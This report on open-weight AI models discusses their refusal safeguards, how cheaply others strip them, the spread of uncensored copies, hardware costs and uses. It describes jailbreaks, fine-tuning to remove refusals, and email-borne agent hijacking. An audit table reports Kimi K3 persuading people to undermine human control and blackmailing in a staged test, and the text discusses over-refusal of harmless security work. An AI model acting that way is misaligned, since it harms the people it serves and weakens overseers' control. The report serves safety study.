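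By August Meta had changed course again. It published Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, and promised to release the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2. In another essay, Zuckerberg complained that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, so that "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals" if they lead (Chan, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026). He also defended distillation from other companies' models, which helps Meta because it is behind its rivals. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) adds that he wanted the United States to lower its barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones.

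Meta kept the promise on 15 October, when it released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, under a licence with "limited commercial terms". By then Meta had been offering a better model, Muse Spark 1.3, for six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that when 1.3 came out in September, Meta had not decided whether to publish its weights. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, was calling 1.3 competitive with Claude Fable 5.1. Meta released the model it had already replaced without committing to release the stronger one, which looks more like a commercial calculation than the principle in either essay.

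The release also raised a safety problem that Meta had not faced with the closed versions. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) had found that version 1.1 reached the "high risk" threshold of the company's framework before safeguards. Meta released it after adding several layers of protection that, by its account, reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta says that it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety post-training because filters on its servers cannot protect a downloaded copy, and that the model met the framework's requirements for release. The announcement gives no figures on how well that training withstands attempts to remove it.

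OpenAI had approached the same problem differently a year earlier. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers assumed that someone would remove the refusals, so they trained the model for misuse themselves. They used reinforcement learning with access to a web browser for biology, and practice challenges for hacking. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level. In biology it was slightly ahead of the open-weight models already available. OpenAI had also filtered some material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. The misuse test measures how much harm a model could do without its refusals, so the result holds even if someone removes them. OpenAI could pass it more easily because gpt-oss was weaker than its best model, GPT-5, which it released two days later without weights.

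xAI, now SpaceXAI, has also published models it had moved on from. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Grok 4 was already on sale. Mistral has less reason to hold back. It sells to European companies and public bodies that want to run AI on their own hardware, and it published its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling in July. Its earlier product, Tinker, is a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, so a downloadable model of its own gives customers another reason to use it.

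Companies with a strong closed product to sell tend to publish older or weaker models, while Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral publish their best models or ones close to them. What a company releases probably depends more on how it earns money than on how famous it is.

### How often models refuse as released

If fame made developers careful, the best-known companies' models would refuse most reliably. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, collected results from HELM Safety, a set of five tests run by Stanford. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. One of the tests, HarmBench, consists of requests for help with harmful acts. The average also includes tests of social bias and of whether the model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

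| Company | Model | Weights published | HarmBench | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | No | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Yes | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Grok-4 | No | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Google has one of the world's most valuable brands, but its closed model did no better on HarmBench than Meta's open one. Grok-4, a closed model from Elon Musk's company, did worse than DeepSeek's model. But these models are old, and the companies differ clearly on only one of the five tests. On SimpleSafetyTests, which uses blunt dangerous requests, every model scored at least 0.92.

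In newer tests, some open-weight models score about as well on safety as closed ones. The cloud company Ubicloud compared Claude with three open-weight models on standard safety benchmarks. Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra came within 1.4 points of Claude, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro averaged 78.9 out of 100, compared with Nemotron's 93.6. Ubicloud warns against reading too much into the near tie, because refusal scores on these benchmarks are close to their maximum.

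CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show what such benchmarks can miss. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used known jailbreaks, which are phrasings designed to get around refusals. CAISI then gave the model ten tasks that involved attacking real software step by step but stated no bad intent. The model never refused during these tasks, which lasted up to 300 turns.

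In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but far more than American ones. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights, while the American models had the filters that ordinary customers get. That difference matters for assessing misuse risk, but it makes the gap in refusal training between Z.ai and the American developers look larger than it is.

The nonprofit SaferAI found even less restraint in GLM-5.2, which refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology that serves both medicine and weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The two sets of results are compatible if GLM-5.2 mostly reacts to stated intent, refusing a person who announces a crime but helping one who presents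 the same work as a technical job. Refusing the second person has a downside, since security professionals do this work legitimately and Claude's refusals presumably annoy some of them.

Kimi K3's safeguards likewise did not stop it from attempting the attacks that UK AISI and CAISI set it.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) covers other kinds of harm and compares K3 on Moonshot's own service with the published weights running on another company's servers.

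| | Moonshot's service (filter and reasoning on) | Published weights (no filter, reasoning off) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless prompts | 70% | 4% |
| Refused unsafe prompts | 98% | 86.5% |
| Tried to persuade people of something clearly harmful | 0% | 58% |
| Tried to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22–26% |

The first two rows show that the model refuses most unsafe prompts and hardly any harmless ones. The results in the next two rows are much worse, and they show that a model can decline to answer a dangerous question but still write propaganda for a dangerous cause.

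Moonshot's filter is crude. It returned nothing for 93% of the questions in a standard test of biology knowledge. Moonshot evidently restricts K3 more heavily when it runs the model itself, but Agarwal changed two settings at once, so the filter may not account for the whole difference. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because the audit's appendix lists different figures for the refusal test.

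How developers rank on resistance to jailbreaks depends on the test. On StrongREJECT, where a lower score means a more resistant model, Agarwal measured 0.048 for K3, 0.053 for OpenAI's older GPT-4o and 0.203 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro did best with 0.032, although it had come last in Ubicloud's comparison. CAISI found GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks, but the security company F5 gave it only 46.6 points in July 2026, against 81.1 for a Qwen model and 93.1 for Claude Sonnet 5.

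### Politics and other subjects

A model that helps write an exploit may still avoid discussing Tiananmen Square. To measure political censorship, CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking a set of questions in four languages and counted how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. In Chinese, they agreed with about 26%, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. In English, they agreed with 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic with very few.

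This behaviour can remain in the released weights. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that DeepSeek's models showed it even when testers ran them locally, beyond the reach of any filter on DeepSeek's side. Whether a model counts as unrestricted therefore depends on the subject and even the language. K2 Thinking might seem quite open to a student who asks about Chinese history in Spanish, but it would not to a reader in Beijing who asks in Chinese.

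### Why some refusals are weak

The political results show that Chinese developers know how to make a model avoid a subject when they have to. Chinese rules require public chatbots to keep to the party's line, but Chinese law puts less pressure on developers to train refusals that would protect, for example, an American software company. Differences in legal duties therefore explain a good deal about which subjects a model avoids.

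The law cannot explain why Chinese models' scores from F5 differ so much. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, also found that risk varied when it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT put one model in its lowest risk category, three in the next and nine in the middle, and it presumably rated the other two worse. CAICT did not name most of the models, but nine of the 15 were Alibaba's, so some of the differences may be between Alibaba's own models.

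Reputation is a poor general explanation, because Google and xAI are well known and their HarmBench scores don't show strong refusals. It better explains the precautions that Meta and OpenAI took before publishing weights, but both companies also have large safety teams and valuable closed products. The cases here can't separate the effect of reputation from the effects of those two factors, since none involves a famous developer without them or an obscure one with them.

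xAI and Mistral were appealing to people who were tired of being refused. When xAI introduced Grok in 2023, it advertised a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" other systems rejected. Mistral openly stated that its early models came without moderation. The same explanation does not fit Moonshot, which runs a filter that blocked 70% of harmless prompts in a test.

The remaining explanation is that safety teams are small. A small team would produce roughly what the testers found in GLM-5.2 and K3, which refused obviously harmful questions but not long technical tasks, where refusal training takes more work. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2, and Moonshot's launch post for K3 has dozens of benchmarks but none on refusals. However, a company would get the same test results if it deliberately didn't train refusals for long technical tasks because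 security professionals will pay for help with them. Z.ai later trained GLM-5.3 for that work.

Another CAISI finding suggests that the level of refusal was a choice. Public attacks, such as instructions hidden in an email the model had to read, never hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. It also resisted new attacks for longer than other open-weight models did. Protection against hijacking benefits the customer who runs the agent, whereas refusing to write an exploit benefits a stranger. Z.ai apparently had people who could do this kind of work and assigned them to protections that paying customers would notice.

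Developers' priorities can also change quickly. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June without announcing a delay, but held back GLM-5.3 two months later. Moonshot published K3 in July, and by October it was removing material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data. In the meantime, the models had become better at hacking, and two governments had started to publish test results about them. Either development could have made the companies more careful. Concern for their reputation could have too, since K3 had made Moonshot much better known by the autumn.

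## Versions with the refusals removed by others

Moonshot AI and Z.ai grew more careful during 2026, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can still change them so that the model stops refusing. This costs very little compared with training, so a person with no connection to the developer can remove the refusals from a model near the frontier.

### What removal costs next to training

Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Z.ai spent roughly $27 million, more than 20,000 times as much, on final training runs in the year to mid-2025, before it made GLM-5.3. The $1,200 figure comes from a personal blog post about Anthropic's tests of the model, so it deserves some caution, but older figures are similarly low. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites a team that stripped most of the protections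 from a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 for less than $200.

Removal has also become easier. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in Michigan Public's report that removing refusals used to take a senior data scientist, but now anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can do it. That can only be true of small models, since the largest ones do not fit on a laptop. Some people weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can wear down a model's safety training.

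Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. Even so, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they tested Claude with its safeguards on, presumably including filters that don't come with downloaded weights. But if GLM-5.3's refusals fail that often, removing them mostly saves users the trouble of getting around them, which makes the model an imperfect example of outsiders undoing a developer's precautions.

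Meta and Google fit the argument better. Both train their open-weight models to refuse some requests, and a large share of the modified versions with the refusals removed are built from those models.

### How many modified models there are

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a site where people publish models' files on pages called repositories. Sokhansanj searched the repositories' names, tags and descriptions for words that people use to advertise missing safeguards. The search ended on 9 September 2025 and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs started with a similar keyword search, then used GPT-5 to sort the results and discard false matches.

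| | Period | What the count includes | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | Repositories that matched the keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Repositories that GPT-5 judged to involve the removal of safeguards | 12,360 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models modified with one popular method | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |

The three counts measure different things, so they do not form a single growth curve. Of the 12,360 repositories 10a Labs counted, 8,164 were compressed copies that are easier to run on home computers, and only 3,471 were original modified models. The rest were datasets for removing refusals and blends of several models.

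10a Labs' figures show fast growth. People published about 89 original modified models a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once new software had automated the work. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Sokhansanj had seen growth slowing in mid-2025 and suggested that developers were releasing fewer notable models to modify, but any slowdown was brief.

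The download figure can overstate the number of users, because somebody who runs a model on a fresh cloud server each day downloads it again each time. But Hugging Face gave no figure for about a tenth of the repositories, which makes the total too low. One ordinary small model from Alibaba had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all 8,608 repositories together. Modified models made up less than half a percent of the more than 2 million models on the site.

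Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The requests covered subjects such as election disinformation, criminal instructions and evading regulations, and nearly all were plain questions with no attempt to trick the model. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300, its judgement of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time.

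The exact difference is less certain than the grading. Sokhansanj picked the 20 models to cover the main families and sizes rather than at random, and most had no unmodified counterpart in the test. But a gap of 60 points is too large for these factors alone to explain. Model size made little difference, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion.

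Most modified models are far from the frontier. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data is about 8 billion parameters, and 41% of 10a Labs' entries have between 3 billion and 8 billion. Kimi K3, by comparison, has 2.8 trillion. Thousands of small modified models are therefore poor evidence that an unrestricted frontier model exists, and a single modified copy of GLM-5.3 is stronger evidence than all of them combined.

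The counts are better evidence about whose models people modify. Versions of Meta's Llama made up just over half of Sokhansanj's repositories. In 10a Labs' data, 57% of the modified models descend from Western ones, chiefly Meta's, Google's and Mistral's. The share of new repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes the rise to the wide use of Alibaba's Qwen models, not to a preference for Chinese ones. People seem to modify whichever models are popular and capable, and careful refusal training does little to deter them.

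Microsoft's Phi models may be an exception. Their share fell from 3.5% to 1.4% after March 2025, and Sokhansanj suggests that their refusals may be harder to remove. But people may have lost interest in Phi.

A few accounts handle much of the distribution. Downloads from five of them made up 60.6% of the total Sokhansanj tracked, and three made 52% of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' data. One of those three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. The loss hardly affects supply, because these accounts mostly compress models that other people made and published, and each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, often under other accounts or on other sites.

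### Abliteration's version of GLM-5.3

Few companies were selling hosted access to modified models in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on a large marketplace. 10a Labs describes a company that had hired a hobbyist to make an uncensored model for its customers, but that model had only 24 billion parameters.

On 31 August 2026 Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 with most of its refusals removed. Z.ai had released the original that month. Abliteration had existed for about a year and advertised AI that "doesn't say no", according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

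Its new product started from GLM-5.3, a very capable model. In Anthropic's tests, as Vonk reports them, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected security defenders because it considered the model too dangerous for general release, did so in 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of other open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

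Abliteration says it removed only GLM-5.3's refusals and left its reasoning and coding unchanged. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the earlier research that Sokhansanj reviews also found no substantial loss of general ability from removing refusals. Customers could therefore probably buy hacking ability close to Mythos Preview's about five months after Anthropic decided to restrict that model.

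The intended customers listed on the company's web page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, include red teams, who attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses, and trust-and-safety teams, who need examples of abuse to train their filters. The page also lists machine-learning researchers, companies that generate training data, and defence and government contractors. A customer whose software already uses OpenAI's API can switch by changing the address it connects to.

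A spokesperson for Abliteration told Gizmodo that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and they cannot make images or video. Customers set any other limits by writing rules for when the service allows, refuses, rewrites or redacts a request, or escalates it for review. The service sends a record of each decision to the customer's systems.

Such rules help an employer control its staff, but a criminal customer has no reason to write any. Abliteration also advertises "zero retention by default", which presumably means it does not keep customers' requests. If so, investigators could not count on finding records there.

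Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the release was a wake-up call for American policymakers. McGuire found it alarming that US companies were "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation" and that American technology was helping people build and run such models. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the release a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market of companies selling altered versions of other developers' models.

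Abliteration's ready-made service gives a good deal of help to people without servers or expertise, and refusals probably deter such people more than they deter professionals. Abliteration could point out that a government or a large criminal group did not need its help, because Z.ai had already published the weights.

### The case for removing refusals

A security tester's request for a working attack looks much like a criminal's, so a model that refuses one will usually refuse the other. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology, Gizmodo reports. SaferAI's researchers had the same trouble when they tested Claude Opus 4.7.

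Schwartz, whose company tests models for AI developers, accepts that models without guardrails have legitimate uses, such as security research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, says police may use a modified model to simulate possible attacks. Fasano and colleagues criticize GLM-5.3 but also say its abilities can help defenders.

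The maker of one removal tool argues in Michigan Public's report that a handful of companies currently decide what is acceptable for a model to discuss, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power for good. This political argument applies to more people than the security one, since it would give everyone a claim to an unrestricted model, whatever their job.

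AI companies can also meet the needs of security testers by giving vetted people a model with fewer restrictions. Defenders to whom Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But freelance testers and students are less likely than large companies to get such access, and an unrestricted service is open to them too. The needs of security testers justify selling to customers whose work the seller has checked, but are a weaker reason for selling to anyone who signs up.

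### What a developer can do before release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot stop people from removing the refusals, so any defence has to come before release. Casper and colleagues reviewed the options and judged that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make that as much work as possible.

Filtering the training data has produced the best results so far. In a 2025 experiment, O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before pre-training. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models trained on data filtered this way were more than ten times as resistant to learning the removed material later as models protected by methods applied after pre-training. A review by Casper and colleagues, which O'Brien co-wrote, reports that the filtering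 added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filter also discarded many harmless documents.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can keep a model from learning a whole scientific field but does little to preserve simple tendencies, such as declining harmful requests. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss proved ineffective, so the results seem to depend heavily on how a developer filters. A developer may discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run, and fixing it means training the model again.

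O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model still answered questions about biological threats well when they gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Models increasingly search the web themselves, although a model without expertise in a subject may be worse at finding and judging sources on it, as people without expertise are. Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

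Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than biology, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro's training data take little ability away from attackers, and defenders who use the model to look for flaws lose the same ability.

A developer can instead train the model to resist tampering. Inventors of such methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same models, even the best protections fail after several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Ordinary safety training fails within dozens of steps. The longer-lasting methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes the model less attractive to honest users as well.

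Even much better resistance might not help. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they probably have small models in mind, given the $1,200 for GLM-5.3. An attacker also has to collect suitable examples, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists how well these defences work in the real world as a key gap in the evidence.

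Releasing a model in stages doesn't reduce its capability. The developer first gives access to a small group or through an API, watches for unexpected uses, and improves the safeguards before publishing the weights. Z.ai did a short version of this with GLM-5.3. The delay gives defenders time to prepare, but anyone can still download the weights once it ends, and Abliteration was selling its version of GLM-5.3 before the end of the month.

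More technical kinds of partial release are not ready for large models. A developer can keep some layers of a model on its own servers, but this slows every answer, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Encryption schemes that let users run a model without being able to read its weights work only for models with tens of millions of parameters.

Few developers had reported using any of these defences by October 2025. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of that year. Six reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, two of them in three sentences or fewer. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release, and only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after tampering. Companies may do more than they report, and Moonshot and Z.ai have both taken precautions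 since then.

Withholding the weights is the only measure that reliably keeps strangers from altering them, provided nobody steals them. It doesn't make the model less capable, but everyone outside the company loses the benefits of open weights. The benefits Tse and colleagues list are research that needs direct access to a model's internals, use on private data that must stay on the owner's premises, and adaptation to languages that commercial developers neglect. A developer can still publish a withheld model later, which is a reason to wait when test results are unclear.

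A developer that waits to publish its weights protects only its own model. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, Abliteration could have started from Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had published in July. K3 was weaker at hacking, so Abliteration's customers would have had a worse product until another developer published a better model.

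## What it takes to run these models, and what they are used for

Kimi K3 is free to download, but very few people own a computer that can run it. Renting enough chips costs tens of thousands of dollars a month, whereas a small model runs on a laptop. What people can do with an unrestricted model therefore depends on its size and on whether someone else will run it for them.

### Why Kimi K3 needs so much memory

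K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot publishes most of them as 4-bit numbers. A byte is 8 bits, so each parameter takes half a byte:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB)

At 16 bits per parameter, the files would take 5.6 TB. In *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 问舟 (2026) gives the same two figures for K3.1 Pro and concludes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running it.

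For each token, K3 uses only 16 of the 896 blocks of weights in a layer. But the next token may need different blocks, so a server that has to answer quickly keeps all of them in its GPUs' memory.

K3 actually needs closer to 1.6 TB of memory, judging by the dimensions in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. It has 92 layers, each with 896 blocks of about 33 million weights, for a total of 2.72 trillion weights. Every 32 of these weights share a scaling factor, which is normally 8 bits. This raises the average from 4 to 4.25 bits per weight, so the blocks take up 1.45 TB. Moonshot left the rest of the model, including the parts that process context, uncompressed at 16 bits per weight, which adds 0.1 to 0.2 TB. Each conversation also needs memory, roughly 30 gigabytes (GB) if it fills K3's million-token limit.

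A server with eight of Nvidia's H100s has 0.64 TB of GPU memory, so running K3 takes at least three such servers. A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 TB, so two are enough. A server with eight of the newer B300s has about 2.3 TB and could hold K3 by itself. Moonshot AI recommends using at least 64 GPUs or similar chips, with very fast connections between them, because K3 runs more efficiently that way.

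### Renting chips or paying per token

Renting an H100 costs roughly $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, based on Denain and Wu's range for the H800, which is nearly the same chip.

| Cluster | Per hour at $2 a chip | Per month at $2 a chip | Monthly range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 H100s, enough to hold K3 | $48 | $35,000 | $26,000–53,000 |
| 64 H100s, the number of chips Moonshot recommends | $128 | $93,000 | $70,000–140,000 |

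The upper end is probably more realistic in late 2026, since Anthropic reported in November that short-term capacity cost significantly more than capacity under long contracts. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, so buying 64 would cost well over $1 million up front.

Moonshot's own service charges $15 per million tokens that K3 generates and $3 per million tokens of input. Input that the servers have already processed costs $0.30 per million. A coding agent resends the whole conversation at each step, so more than 90% of its input qualifies for the lower price, according to Moonshot.

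Suppose a programmer's agent reads 50 million tokens in a day, 90% of them at the lower price, and writes 1 million. The input costs 45 × $0.30 + 5 × $3 = $28.50 and the output costs $15, for a total of $43.50. Renting 64 H100s for an eight-hour day would cost $1,024. If an organisation rented them around the clock, it would need about 70 such programmers before the cluster became cheaper than Moonshot's service, or about 26 with the 24-chip cluster. The larger cluster could probably handle 70 programmers, whose work would use less than 2% of its peak speed, but the organisation would also have to pay people to keep it running.

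Hosting companies can charge so little because they share their chips among many customers. One of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues, about twice the volume on OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026. Hosted open-weight models are cheaper than closed ones. In September, Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and 30% as much as Claude Fable 5.

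### What fits on a computer at home

The most common size for a modified model is about 8 billion parameters, which take 4 GB at 4 bits each and fit on an ordinary laptop. A model with 32 billion parameters takes 16 GB and fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on one such card, which then cost under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index that July. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December, so the lag was about eight months. Epoch cautioned that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

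Epoch does not seem to have repeated the measurement, and the newer evidence is rougher. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best open-weight models that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro in May 2024 and May 2026, which had 128 GB of memory both times. The score on the Intelligence Index rose from 10 to 47. The later model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits only when heavily compressed, with many weights cut to about 2 bits, and may then perform worse than its score suggests.

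Osman (2026) forecasts in *The Desktop Frontier* that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Closed models reached that level in November 2025, so if Osman is right, the card will be about two years behind the frontier. That lag is much longer than Epoch found, perhaps because the best models have become so large.

Some capable models are between these sizes. GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller version of Z.ai's model, has 320 billion parameters, or 160 GB at 4 bits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In *a year to fix security*, jyn estimates that the hardware to run a GLM Flash model at home costs $5,000 to $15,000.

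A computer can also keep most of a model in ordinary memory and use the graphics card for part of the work. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes how the company Axel Labs ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has 748 billion parameters, on a single RTX 4090 and a large amount of ordinary memory. The model tied with GLM-5.3 on the October version of the Intelligence Index, so having only one gaming card is no longer a strict limit on which models someone can run.

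The drawback is speed. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, which means reading at least 52 GB of data from memory. Memory in a typical desktop computer delivers about 100 GB a second, so K3 could generate at most two tokens a second, even if it fit. The million tokens in the programmer's example would take about six days.

### Who can use what

A person with one gaming graphics card can run a modified model that no company can monitor or switch off, but the model is probably six months to two years behind the frontier. A model that far behind is still good enough for writing, answering questions, and a good deal of programming.

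An organisation that can spend tens of thousands of dollars a month can run K3.1 Pro, which Raschka put three months behind the best closed model. It can also remove the refusals, which would add little to the bill if this costs about as much as the $1,200 reported for GLM-5.3. The cloud company knows who is renting the chips but does not normally read the model's output. Most organisations have ordinary reasons for running their own models. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists lower costs, data privacy and greater control, and says that many adopters are not dealing with the risks.

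Customers of a hosting company need only a payment card to use the largest models at full speed, but the host can read their requests, add filters and close their accounts. Companies that sell modified models offer the same convenience without the refusals.

### What people use them for

Security testing is the best-documented use, though much of the evidence comes from the models' developers. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai has a model to promote, and its count doesn't show how many of the flaws the projects' maintainers confirmed or fixed.

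Moonshot AI reports that K3 reproduced a set of astrophysics results in about two hours, work that would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. An early version of K3 also did most of the work to speed up the low-level software that Moonshot runs on its GPUs. These examples show what the model can do for people who know it well, but not how many outside researchers use it.

Mozilla describes smaller models running far from any data centre. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Such uses need weights that people can run and adapt themselves, but they don't need a model without refusals.

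Removing refusals matters more for fiction and private work. Novelists who write violent or sexual scenes have reason to want a model that will not refuse, as do lawyers and doctors whose confidential files describe crimes or abuse. It is not known how many of them use one. Michigan Public reported that several people on X said they had used modified models to make pornography.

The same report describes two cases of criminal or extremist interest. Someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get around the safeguards, and another user recommended a tool for removing them. Neither case shows that anyone committed a crime with the help of a modified model, and the person in the chat room may have been boasting.

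The evidence on both beneficial and harmful uses is weak, because a model running on someone's own computer sends its developer no record of how it is used. Researchers have to rely on what people choose to say in public. Companies advertise the uses that make their models look good, while security firms and counter-extremism groups look for harmful ones, so nobody can tell from these reports what share of use is harmful. Download counts don't show what people asked the models, either.

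Hosted use is easier to study than use on private laptops, because nobody can collect the same session data from thousands of separate machines. 问舟 reports that the testing company Arena ranked K3.1 Pro using signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands in more than 17,500 real sessions.

### Attacks built from published fixes

The most concrete evidence on hacking comes from Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. GLM-5.3 failed against Google Chrome, on which they spent about another $100,000.

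The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack after everything else was ready. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. A criminal starting from nothing would probably pay more than $1,000 for the first attack, though perhaps much less than Epoch did.

Epoch used GLM-5.3 through paid hosted services, including Z.ai's, and none of the providers' safeguards intervened. So the attacker in this experiment didn't need a cluster or a modified model. The experiment also helped defenders, because the researchers reported a previously unknown flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the next release.

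### How much risk they add

A modified model adds risk only if it makes harm easier to do than a search engine or a closed model would. The maker of one tool for removing refusals told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that AI is an information system like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. That argument is fair when the information is already online, though the model may still save users time and explain what they don't understand.

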